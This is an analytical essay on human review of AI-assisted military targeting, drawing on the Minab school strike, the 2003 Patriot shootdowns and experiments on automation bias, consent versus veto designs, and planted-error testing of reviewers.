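People caught the error, but only shortly before the boarding. CNN does not explain what made the officials suspicious or what evidence they checked the report against. It could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The other outlets' stories all rely on CNN's four anonymous sources, so they do not confirm the account independently.

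If the original intelligence about the manifest was correct, anyone who compared it with the finished report might have caught the mistake without new evidence. The people who first acted on the report apparently did not compare the two.

Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias, which may be true of the analyst but does not explain why other people believed the report. Officials learned only at the end that AI had helped to produce it, so until then they trusted what looked like a colleague's work. Warning reviewers about automation bias would not help in such a case unless they also knew which documents AI had helped to write.

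It probably also helped that boarding a ship takes time to prepare, because the officials looked again during that time. If commanders had ordered a missile strike based on the same report, the second look might have come too late.

### The school in Minab

A US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, and nobody caught the error in time. Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 that morning, a Saturday, which is the first day of the Iranian working week. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, satellite images show at least six precise strikes inside the naval compound next door, and a seventh appears to have hit the school directly. Other accounts describe several missiles hitting the school.

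The death toll is also uncertain. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, including 168 children.

The US government has said little officially. On May 19, Admiral Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack and said the Pentagon's investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had still not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings. The inquiry remained unpublished in late October.

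According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building itself, not the naval compound, and had been reckless in failing to establish that the building was a school. On this account, the weapon hit its intended target and the mistake was in choosing it.

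"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. The mission also had no access to Iran. It interviewed 73 witnesses, but its report also covered Iran's repression of protesters, as the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, explained in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). According to Shalev, the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

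### Old records and ignored warnings

According to news reports citing unnamed officials, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the strike coordinates from outdated information. Military databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), Chennamkulath similarly writes that the site had changed but nobody had adequately updated the intelligence record.

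Independent evidence about the site was easy to find. According to Newswav, Google Earth shows an outdoor play area there as early as 2017. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the UN mission called the school clearly identifiable. A reviewer who compared the database entry with public satellite images would have had a good chance of noticing the discrepancy.

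Senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence about possible targets was severely out of date, according to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The Pentagon's software for developing targets had built-in alerts to reverify old information, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

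If this is correct, the strike was not purely a common-mode failure. The outdated database could have misled the software and every reviewer about what the building was, but the alerts were warnings not to rely on it. A commander could have seen that the building needed to be checked again without knowing it was a school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

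### What AI contributed

The evidence about AI's role is less clear. In March, officials said investigators had considered whether AI models or other software were to blame, but that human error was more likely, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer. The article said Anthropic's Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

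Later reports described a larger role for AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) says a Pentagon investigation found that AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike, but the Pentagon has not published a report that would let outsiders check this.

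These accounts don't necessarily conflict. Maven could have worked as designed and still recommended the school because the database wrongly listed it as a military facility. Former officials made a similar point about the wider war in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), saying that AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed.

Public evidence doesn't show whether the strike would have happened without AI. A US official told CNN that the failures behind it went back years, so part of the problem may have existed before the military relied so heavily on Maven. But a slower campaign might have given someone time to update the record.

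Very little is known about the human validation. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry. Even if he is right, we still don't know how long that person spent on the target, or whether they saw the alerts or looked at a recent image.

The investigation's independence is also in question. After a notable strike, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, almost always review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. According to Cohen, nobody had ordered that review for Minab by early July. CNN's sources called the omission unprecedented and suggested that the Pentagon was trying to limit damage to its reputation. A US official replied that an inquiry by an outside general had replaced the review because the case needed investigators unconnected to the agencies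 involved in the strike.

That reply makes some sense, because the DIA also maintains the database of potential targets and would have been examining its own records. But the outside inquiry sent its findings to Central Command in April, and according to CNN's sources, only a handful of officers could see what it had learned from interviews. Commanders who were still approving strikes could have used that information to avoid repeating the mistake.

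### Changes to Maven

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building's use is military or civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information about civilian activity near targets and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

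The public information is probably the most valuable addition to the software because it can contradict the military's records. Software that only checks those records against each other might miss an outdated entry that has been copied from one file to another.

Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst uses it to find that a barracks has become a school, someone must also change the original entry, or another unit could later nominate the same building as a target. Some defense officials and outside experts still worry that bad intelligence could lead to deadly mistakes.

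More alerts may not be enough either. If CNN's sources are right, the targeting software had already warned people about old intelligence before the Minab strike, and commanders went ahead anyway. No published data show whether reviewers now catch more outdated records.

### When extra checkers reduce safety

Adding another reviewer can make decisions less safe, and Scott Sagan explains why in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many people wanted more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan argued that more guards do not automatically make a facility more secure.

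A new safeguard can introduce a common-mode failure that defeats the existing ones. For example, a new guard might secretly be working with thieves and help them get past the other guards. If each guard had a 1 percent chance of being an accomplice, a facility with ten guards would have almost a 10 percent chance of employing at least one. In targeting, the greater danger is probably a shared tool. An AI system that briefs every reviewer could pass the same mistake to all of them, even if they previously worked from different sources.

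People may also shirk when they know others are checking. Suppose an equally skilled colleague joins the careful reviewer from the earlier example, who caught 36 of 50 errors. Because they rely on each other, each examines only 45 percent of the nominations instead of 90, and so catches 36 percent of the errors. Even if they worked independently, together they would catch about 59 percent, or 30 of the 50, which is fewer than the careful reviewer caught alone.

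Extra safeguards can encourage people to take more risks. A commander who knows that Maven flags inconsistencies might accept older intelligence or approve targets faster, expecting the software to catch any problems. There is no public evidence that this happened before the Minab strike, which CNN's sources blamed on haste.

Sagan's argument shows that adding checkers can reduce safety, but not that it usually does. In the example, two independent reviewers would still catch more errors than one careful reviewer if each examined at least 59 percent of the nominations. A second reviewer with different information would also be less vulnerable to a common-mode failure, though they could shirk just as easily.

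### Context that no sensor holds

Despite these problems, people can add context that sensors do not record, which is one reason to keep them in the process. Ramos gives the example of a child crouching beside a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers infer the child's intent from the child's behaviour and the surrounding situation, while a computer compares the image with statistical patterns. Petrov similarly used context when he asked whether anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

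People can also consider whether a strike is wise. Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. A lawful strike could still divide an alliance or turn a local community against the forces that depend on its help, and a reviewer could not settle whether it would from a photograph of the target.

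However, human judgment still depends on having the right facts. A policy adviser who believed the school in Minab was a naval building would have considered the consequences of bombing a naval building. People who lived nearby knew it was a school, but that could help only if the information reached someone with a say in the strike.

Ramos's argument is also strongest for soldiers in close combat, who can watch the child for another minute, unlike a commander who approves a list of coordinates from a distant headquarters. Even close to the fighting, context is sometimes not enough, as in Ramos's case in 2009. He opposes letting machines make lethal decisions, but accepts that an AI system flagging contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome that day.

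## Whether a refusal can stop the action, and who answers for an approval

A reviewer who finds good evidence against a strike must also be able to stop it, which depends partly on what the system does when nobody answers. A consent design waits until a person approves, while a veto design goes ahead unless a person objects in time. Engineers also call these management by consent and management by exception. They roughly correspond to having a human in the loop and a human on the loop, respectively.

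### What happens when nobody answers

Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example gets through only 800 of the 1,000 nominations before the strikes are due. If the errors are spread evenly, the other 200 include 10 wrong nominations and 190 sound ones. The reviewer's skill makes no difference to what happens to these 200. Under consent, none of them leads to a strike, so the military avoids 10 mistakes but loses 190 real targets. Under veto, all 200 go ahead.

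The default also determines what happens when a reviewer is unsure. If time runs out while a reviewer is still comparing two photographs, they have in effect refused the strike if the system requires consent, or approved it if the system only allows a veto.

But a consent design does not protect against careless approval. If the reviewer approves the last 200 without reading them, the same 10 wrong strikes follow. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents in which the automation needed their consent. Each descent contained a conflict, either between the goals in an instruction or in how the automation carried it out. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so failed to refuse. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

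Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) tested a veto design with simulated weapons in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. Twelve people, many with military experience, each supervised four armed drones. In three versions of the software, the participant had to give the order to fire. In the fourth, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the participant objected within a window of up to 30 seconds. Messages occasionally cancelled a target, and participants who missed one could destroy the wrong target.

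The veto version produced the best overall scores. Across all versions, participants wrongly destroyed seven targets in the busy session and one in the quiet session. They made more of these mistakes with the veto version than with two of the others, but the fully manual version also did badly, and the differences were far from statistically significant (p = 0.878). With three people per version, only a very large difference could have reached significance. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell still advise caution about veto designs where a mistaken release would have very serious consequences. That advice is sensible, but it rests more on the fact that a veto design acts unless someone stops it than on this experiment.

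*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred automation that acts only with their consent, mainly because it kept them in control. They shifted toward automation that acts unless they veto it when time pressure and workload were high and the task was less critical. People that busy are also the least likely to notice a problem in time to object.

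Timing an objection is difficult. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, a study of air traffic control, Dekker and Woods call it a dilemma because a supervisor who steps in early has little evidence to justify it, while one who waits for clear evidence may have no time left to act.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot air defense system fires only if an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, much of that time as an Army psychologist, and *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and when the Army first fielded it in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991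 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in each step of an engagement.

In March 2003, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery detected it. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It got no reply, most likely because a power fault had disabled the Tornado's answering equipment without alerting the two men aboard.

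The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They could have held fire, and the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They also had little to check the system against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second type of query, which all coalition aircraft used. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to cover models from around the world, including many that were not part of the threat from Iraq.

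The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as launching the missile themselves, so this was apparently a decision by consent. They could refuse, but they had reason to believe that refusing would kill them.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. On April 2, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare. But with the batteries in automatic mode, readying a launcher removed the last barrier to firing, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

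The standby order had created a new approval step, but the person in charge of it either did not know or did not remember that his order would count as approval. Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, so a refusal was still possible after launch, but only during the short flight.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not this war, in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The board wanted more operator control, better identification equipment and a shared picture of the airspace.

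Those numbers also show why "trust the system" was misleading advice. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, so when it fired, it was wrong nearly a fifth of the time. The crews needed to know that error rate, because Patriot sounds extremely reliable if you know only that it shot down two of 41,000 friendly flights.

Hawley was not surprised by the shootdowns. He had warned of such problems in a 1992 paper, and the Army had then cut crews' training and experience. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He also doubts that training can fully prevent the loss of attention on long, quiet watches. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, but similar incidents were still occurring in tests as of 2017.

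After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. This was a strict consent design in which someone outside the unit made the decision. Hawley thinks the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile would often have landed before permission came. No more ballistic missiles arrived, so the rule was never tested against one.

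### What a refusal costs the reviewer

A reviewer may hesitate to refuse even when the design allows it, because the consequences of the two possible mistakes are rarely equal. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a nomination is wrong, E the blame for approving a wrong one, and M the blame for refusing a sound one. A reviewer who cared only about avoiding blame would refuse when

p > M / (M + E)

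If a missed threat brings nine times as much blame as an approved error, the reviewer refuses only when at least 90 percent sure that the nomination is wrong. If an approved error brings nine times as much blame as a missed threat, the reviewer refuses when at least 10 percent sure. Real reviewers care about more than blame, but the formula shows how an institution can move the threshold by changing how it assigns blame, without changing its written rules.

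Fear of blame can push reviewers toward either approval or refusal. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites evidence that American judges often override software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial. A likely reason is that crimes by released defendants make the news and needless jailings do not. In targeting, reviewers would feel pressure to approve strikes after a launcher escaped and later killed soldiers, and to refuse them after a widely reported strike on a school.

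Green notes that some agencies require written justification and a supervisor's approval for overriding an algorithm. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreement the easier choice. The careful reviewer in the earlier example rejected about 84 nominations per thousand. If each rejection took 15 minutes to justify and an approval took one click, refusing would add 21 hours of work per thousand nominations. Such a system is formally a consent design, but it works more like a veto design.

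Rank adds to the pressure, since a junior analyst who refuses a target may be contradicting the commander who wants it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) suggests that something similar may have happened at Three Mile Island, where managers reportedly treated safety regulations as empty formalities and operators with doubts may have kept quiet. A fast tempo makes this worse because the reviewer has less time to gather evidence that would persuade a superior.

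### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator, who takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The term reverses the purpose of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator has only limited control over what the system does, but is the easiest person to connect with the result.

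Early headlines blamed human error for the accident at Three Mile Island, but no instrument in the control room directly showed the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, and managers had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe that clogged. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes how the Navy at first blamed the crew when the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

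The Patriot shootdowns fit the idea only partly. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and a product of hindsight, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. However, NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that a military investigation found soldiers had violated launch procedures, though the published summary did not say how. White's father, a former combat pilot, told Ricks that he did not hold the soldiers responsible (*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, 2004).

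In the Tornado case, US investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and the military disciplined no one, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight groups of contributing factors, from the software's criteria to the planning of flight routes. That is probably fairer than singling out an operator, but it also means that no individual answered for the two deaths.

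Elish's cases show that misplaced blame happens. They can't show how often, since she chose well-known accidents.

### How an oversight rule can lower standards

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that most people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He warns that officials who believe a person will catch the errors may adopt software they would otherwise have rejected, and can blame that person if it fails.

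He gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a faulty facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time. The department, whose leaders had chosen the software, disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

Courts can reason similarly. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a software risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that must not change any decision has no purpose.

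The earlier catch rates show how this could get people killed in targeting. Suppose a military would accept at most 14 wrong strikes per thousand nominations. Without reviewers, it would have to reject software that makes 50 errors per thousand. If it assumes that careful reviewers will stop 72 percent of those errors, it can accept the same software. But if the reviewers are hurried and stop only 10 percent, 45 errors get through, more than three times what the military would have accepted without human approval.

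Green has good evidence that officials use oversight to defend flawed tools, since they say so in public documents. The claim that standards fall is harder to establish because it requires knowing what an agency would have bought without the oversight rule, and his examples don't show that. He also cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

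He does not propose removing people. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. Militaries could not publish all of that for a secret targeting system, but a legislative committee might review the justification instead.

### The case for a named approver

Defenders of human approval can reply that somebody must answer for a strike. A court cannot try a program, and without a named approver, the commander, the analyst and the supplier could each blame the others. With a signature, investigators also know whom to ask about what the reviewer saw and when. The Pentagon takes this view when it places responsibility with the operator and the chain of command.

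People who expect to answer for a decision may also take more care over it, which would fit the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding on accountability. But care helps only with errors a reviewer can find. Punishing someone for an error that an outdated database hid would not prevent the next one, and it might teach reviewers to protect themselves with paperwork or to refuse almost everything.

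This reply and Elish's criticism are compatible if each person is responsible for what they controlled. The reviewer could answer for ignoring a visible warning, the commander for allowing 20 seconds per target, and the official for accepting software with known faults. Holding only the reviewer responsible would give the commander and the official little reason to change anything.

Some of this dispute can be tested. Militaries could plant known errors among nominations and compare reviewers who sign individually with reviewers who approve anonymously, giving both groups the same time and information. If those who signed caught more errors without wrongly rejecting many more nominations, that would show that signing gives reviewers an incentive to take care. The best evidence on Green's claim would be procurement records showing whether buyers accepted higher error rates or less testing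 once they could count on a human reviewer. Complete disciplinary records from past accidents would test Elish's claim by showing whether operators were punished for faults that commanders and suppliers had been better able to fix.

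## What makes reviewers catch more errors

Reviewers who are free to refuse a strike still have to notice what is wrong with it. Researchers have tested several changes to the review that might help, mostly outside the military. The changes that help usually slow the review or lead people to reject more good advice.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think when they decide, such as a checklist or a diagnostic "time-out" in a hospital. In one version, reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's advice. They can then compare the two, and a conflict gives them a reason to look again.

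Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants worked without it, and some saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used forcing designs, which made them answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

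| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled people's accuracy on the meals the AI got wrong, although people without AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these results imply that people in the forcing designs did worse when it was right, by very roughly five points. Such a loss matters more when the AI makes fewer errors. If only 5 percent of its suggestions were wrong, the same gains and losses would lower overall accuracy by about four points. The forcing step could still be worthwhile in targeting, where a wrong strike may be far worse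 than a missed target.

The experiment showed no clear difference among the three forcing designs. Participants found them more complex than the immediate suggestion, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from them.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, had trainee teachers judge classroom problems either before or after seeing an AI recommendation. Half of the recommendations were deliberately misleading. When the advice was misleading, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.9 times as high for those who judged first. For example, if 40 percent of those who saw the advice first were right, about 56 percent of those who judged first would be. When the advice was good, those who judged first did slightly worse (odds ratio 0.82, 95 percent confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13). That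 difference could be due to chance, but the interval is also consistent with a real loss of accuracy.

Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's advice may not take much longer. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022), radiologists who had to make a provisional decision first spent no more time on the task, though they rated the AI's advice as less useful.

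Using this order in targeting would require hiding the software's answer at first. An analyst could receive the image and location of a building, write down what it appears to be, and only then learn that the software labeled it a rocket storage site. This would be harder for a commander, who usually sees a finished brief.

The software also shouldn't receive the analyst's answer before producing its own, because it may then repeat the analyst's mistake. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with doctors, compared the doctor's three initial diagnoses with the AI's output in a sample of 58 cases. The output included all three diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when the AI had received them first, and in 3 percent when it had not.

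### Explanations and confidence scores

In experiments, explaining the software's reasoning to reviewers often makes its advice more persuasive without helping them find the faulty step. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment gave no sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites an earlier study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations increased acceptance whether or not the AI was right.

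Written reasons from an AI may also weaken the protection that expertise gives. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on teaching decisions. Tutors answered wrongly 66 percent of the time and the public 76 percent when they saw only the AI's wrong label. When the AI gave written reasons, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

A better display can save reviewers time without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed an interface that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. If a commander asked reviewers whether a new display like this helped, they would probably say yes, even if their accuracy had not improved.

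Confidence scores have a similar weakness. One of Buçinca's designs showed participants the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain, and they did no better than people who saw only the explanation. A score can also be high when the record behind it is outdated. The date and source of each record would help a reviewer more than a score, because they show what to check.

### Training and experience of failure

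Teaching people about automation bias does not reliably protect them from it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. According to AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, the 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to spot its errors. Half then received AI suggestions with errors planted in three of six cases, and the errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm without eliminating it.

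The West Point experiment doesn't show whether practice helps reviewers catch more errors either, because the cadets could have outperformed young civilians due to how they were selected or how hard they tried. A better test would give half of a group of cadets practice with software that fails in known ways, then compare how many errors each half catches.

Letting reviewers see the system fail looks more promising than instructing them. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who learned the right answer after each conversation followed a consistently wrong model far less often than people who did not. However, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they worked manually.

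Training reviewers on AI failures takes them away from their work and may teach them to distrust good advice too. Instructors should therefore mix faulty nominations with sound ones, and count both the faulty ones that reviewers approve and the sound ones they reject.

### Planting known errors

Airports have long used a method that could directly measure how many errors an approval step catches. Software called threat image projection occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When a screener raises the alarm, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again with the fake image removed. Screeners practise on threats they would otherwise almost never see, and the airport learns how many each person catches.

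Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items in their baggage. Screeners who caught more fakes also tended to do better in the covert tests. Overall, screeners found 79 percent of the smuggled items and a larger share of the fakes. A unit that planted errors among its nominations should expect the scores to overstate how many real errors its reviewers catch.

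Some fakes, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in a tray, are easy to spot because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found such flaws in about one in six images. They estimated that without the badly aligned images, screeners would have missed 12.8 percent of the fakes instead of 11.7 percent, so such flaws can't explain much of the gap.

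Planting errors can also help reviewers catch real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for two letters among similar-looking shapes. Adding 50 displays with planted letters to 150 real displays gave students a third more to search, but it raised detection of the real letters from 68.0 to 75.6 percent without a significant rise in false alarms. In another experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that the researchers never planted. A unit that planted only misidentified vehicles therefore shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at noticing outdated records.

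Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found less encouraging results when they compared planted targets with the system used in the Australian state of Victoria, where two people read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Volunteers searched for letters in one experiment and simulated tumours in another. Planting targets raised both correct detections and false alarms, and they found no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from harmless shapes. It also slowed people down. In the letter experiment, they took 22.8 seconds to decide that nothing was there, compared with 13.5 under the two-reader system. Planting targets in an approval step might therefore stop more bad strikes mainly by making reviewers more likely to reject any strike.

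Caruso and colleagues found that feedback on every item strengthened the low-prevalence effect. This is probably because most of that feedback confirms that nothing is wrong. They also describe experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback only during the bursts, made people more willing to report targets afterwards. Reviewers might therefore benefit more from feedback on planted errors than from repeated confirmation that their approvals were sound.

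Applying this to targeting would be slow. Buser's team needed about 100 fakes per screener for a rough comparison between individuals, and several times as many for decisions about someone's job. The airport planted fakes in 2.9 percent of bags. At that rate, a reviewer would have to check about 3,450 nominations to see 100 fakes. At half an hour per nomination, that would take about 215 eight-hour shifts. A team of 20 would together see 100 fakes in about 11 shifts each, enough for a rough estimate of the team's catch rate.

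Testing reviewers with fake nominations is also dangerous. If a reviewer approved one and the software failed to withdraw it, the nomination could continue toward a weapon, whereas a fake bomb that a screener misses disappears from the screen. A training copy of the system would be safer, but reviewers who know they are in training may be unusually careful.

### Second reviewers and limits on workload

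The evidence on adding a second reader is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which it reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and another in which it did not. Chen and Howe note that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. Both readers in the Victorian system look at the same image, so the system doesn't test the value of adding a second source of information. The case for separate sources rests on the earlier calculations and on experience in nuclear safety, and it needs a direct trial.

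Giving each of 1,000 nominations a second half-hour review would take another 500 hours. Reviewing only the riskiest tenth again would take 50 hours, but would miss errors in nominations that wrongly looked safe. The second reviewer should consult the separate source before reading the first reviewer's decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends choosing an overseer who does not benefit from approval, which in targeting would rule out anyone whose performance rating depends on the number of strikes.

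Some evidence from airports supports limiting how long people review. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Zurich research centre, describes a study in which screeners' detection began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high. At the airport that Buser's team studied, screeners usually changed positions about every 20 minutes. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that mammogram readers mostly improved as they went on, perhaps because the images stay in view and readers can take as long as they need.

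Reviewing a nomination is closer to reading a mammogram when there is no deadline, and closer to airport screening when there is a queue. A 20-minute limit would interrupt a half-hour review, so a cap on nominations per shift would make more sense. The evidence doesn't show what the cap should be, and any cap means hiring more reviewers or letting nominations wait.

A minimum review time is easier to enforce, but probably does little by itself. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which making people wait before answering did not eliminate the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. In Buçinca's waiting design, people waited before they saw the advice, which gave them a reason to form their own view. A reviewer who has already read the recommendation might let the extra time pass without checking it.

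### Why the override rate can mislead

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. It is easy to collect, but the same rate can come from very different reviews. The table gives four examples, each based on 1,000 nominations. The first two reviewers reject no sound nominations, and the third is the careful reviewer from the earlier example.

| Software and reviewer | Wrong nominations | Rejections | Correct rejections | Errors let through |
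|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, attentive reviewer | 7 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Poor software, passive reviewer | 50 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Poor software, careful reviewer | 50 | 84 | 36 | 14 |
| Poor software, reviewer who rejects at random | 50 | 84 | 4 | 46 |

An override rate alone doesn't show how carefully reviewers are checking. A rate of 0.5 percent could mean that the software is good or that nobody is checking it, and a rate of 8.4 percent could come from careful work or from guessing. If a commander set a target for overrides, reviewers could meet it by rejecting sound but unimportant nominations. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases.

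The rate is more informative alongside a separate measure of the software's errors. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an operator who never overrides a machine that is known to make errors is not reviewing it. That is a fair conclusion over a long period, but a short record without overrides is weak evidence, because a reviewer using the good software in the table would encounter fewer than one error in 100 nominations on average.

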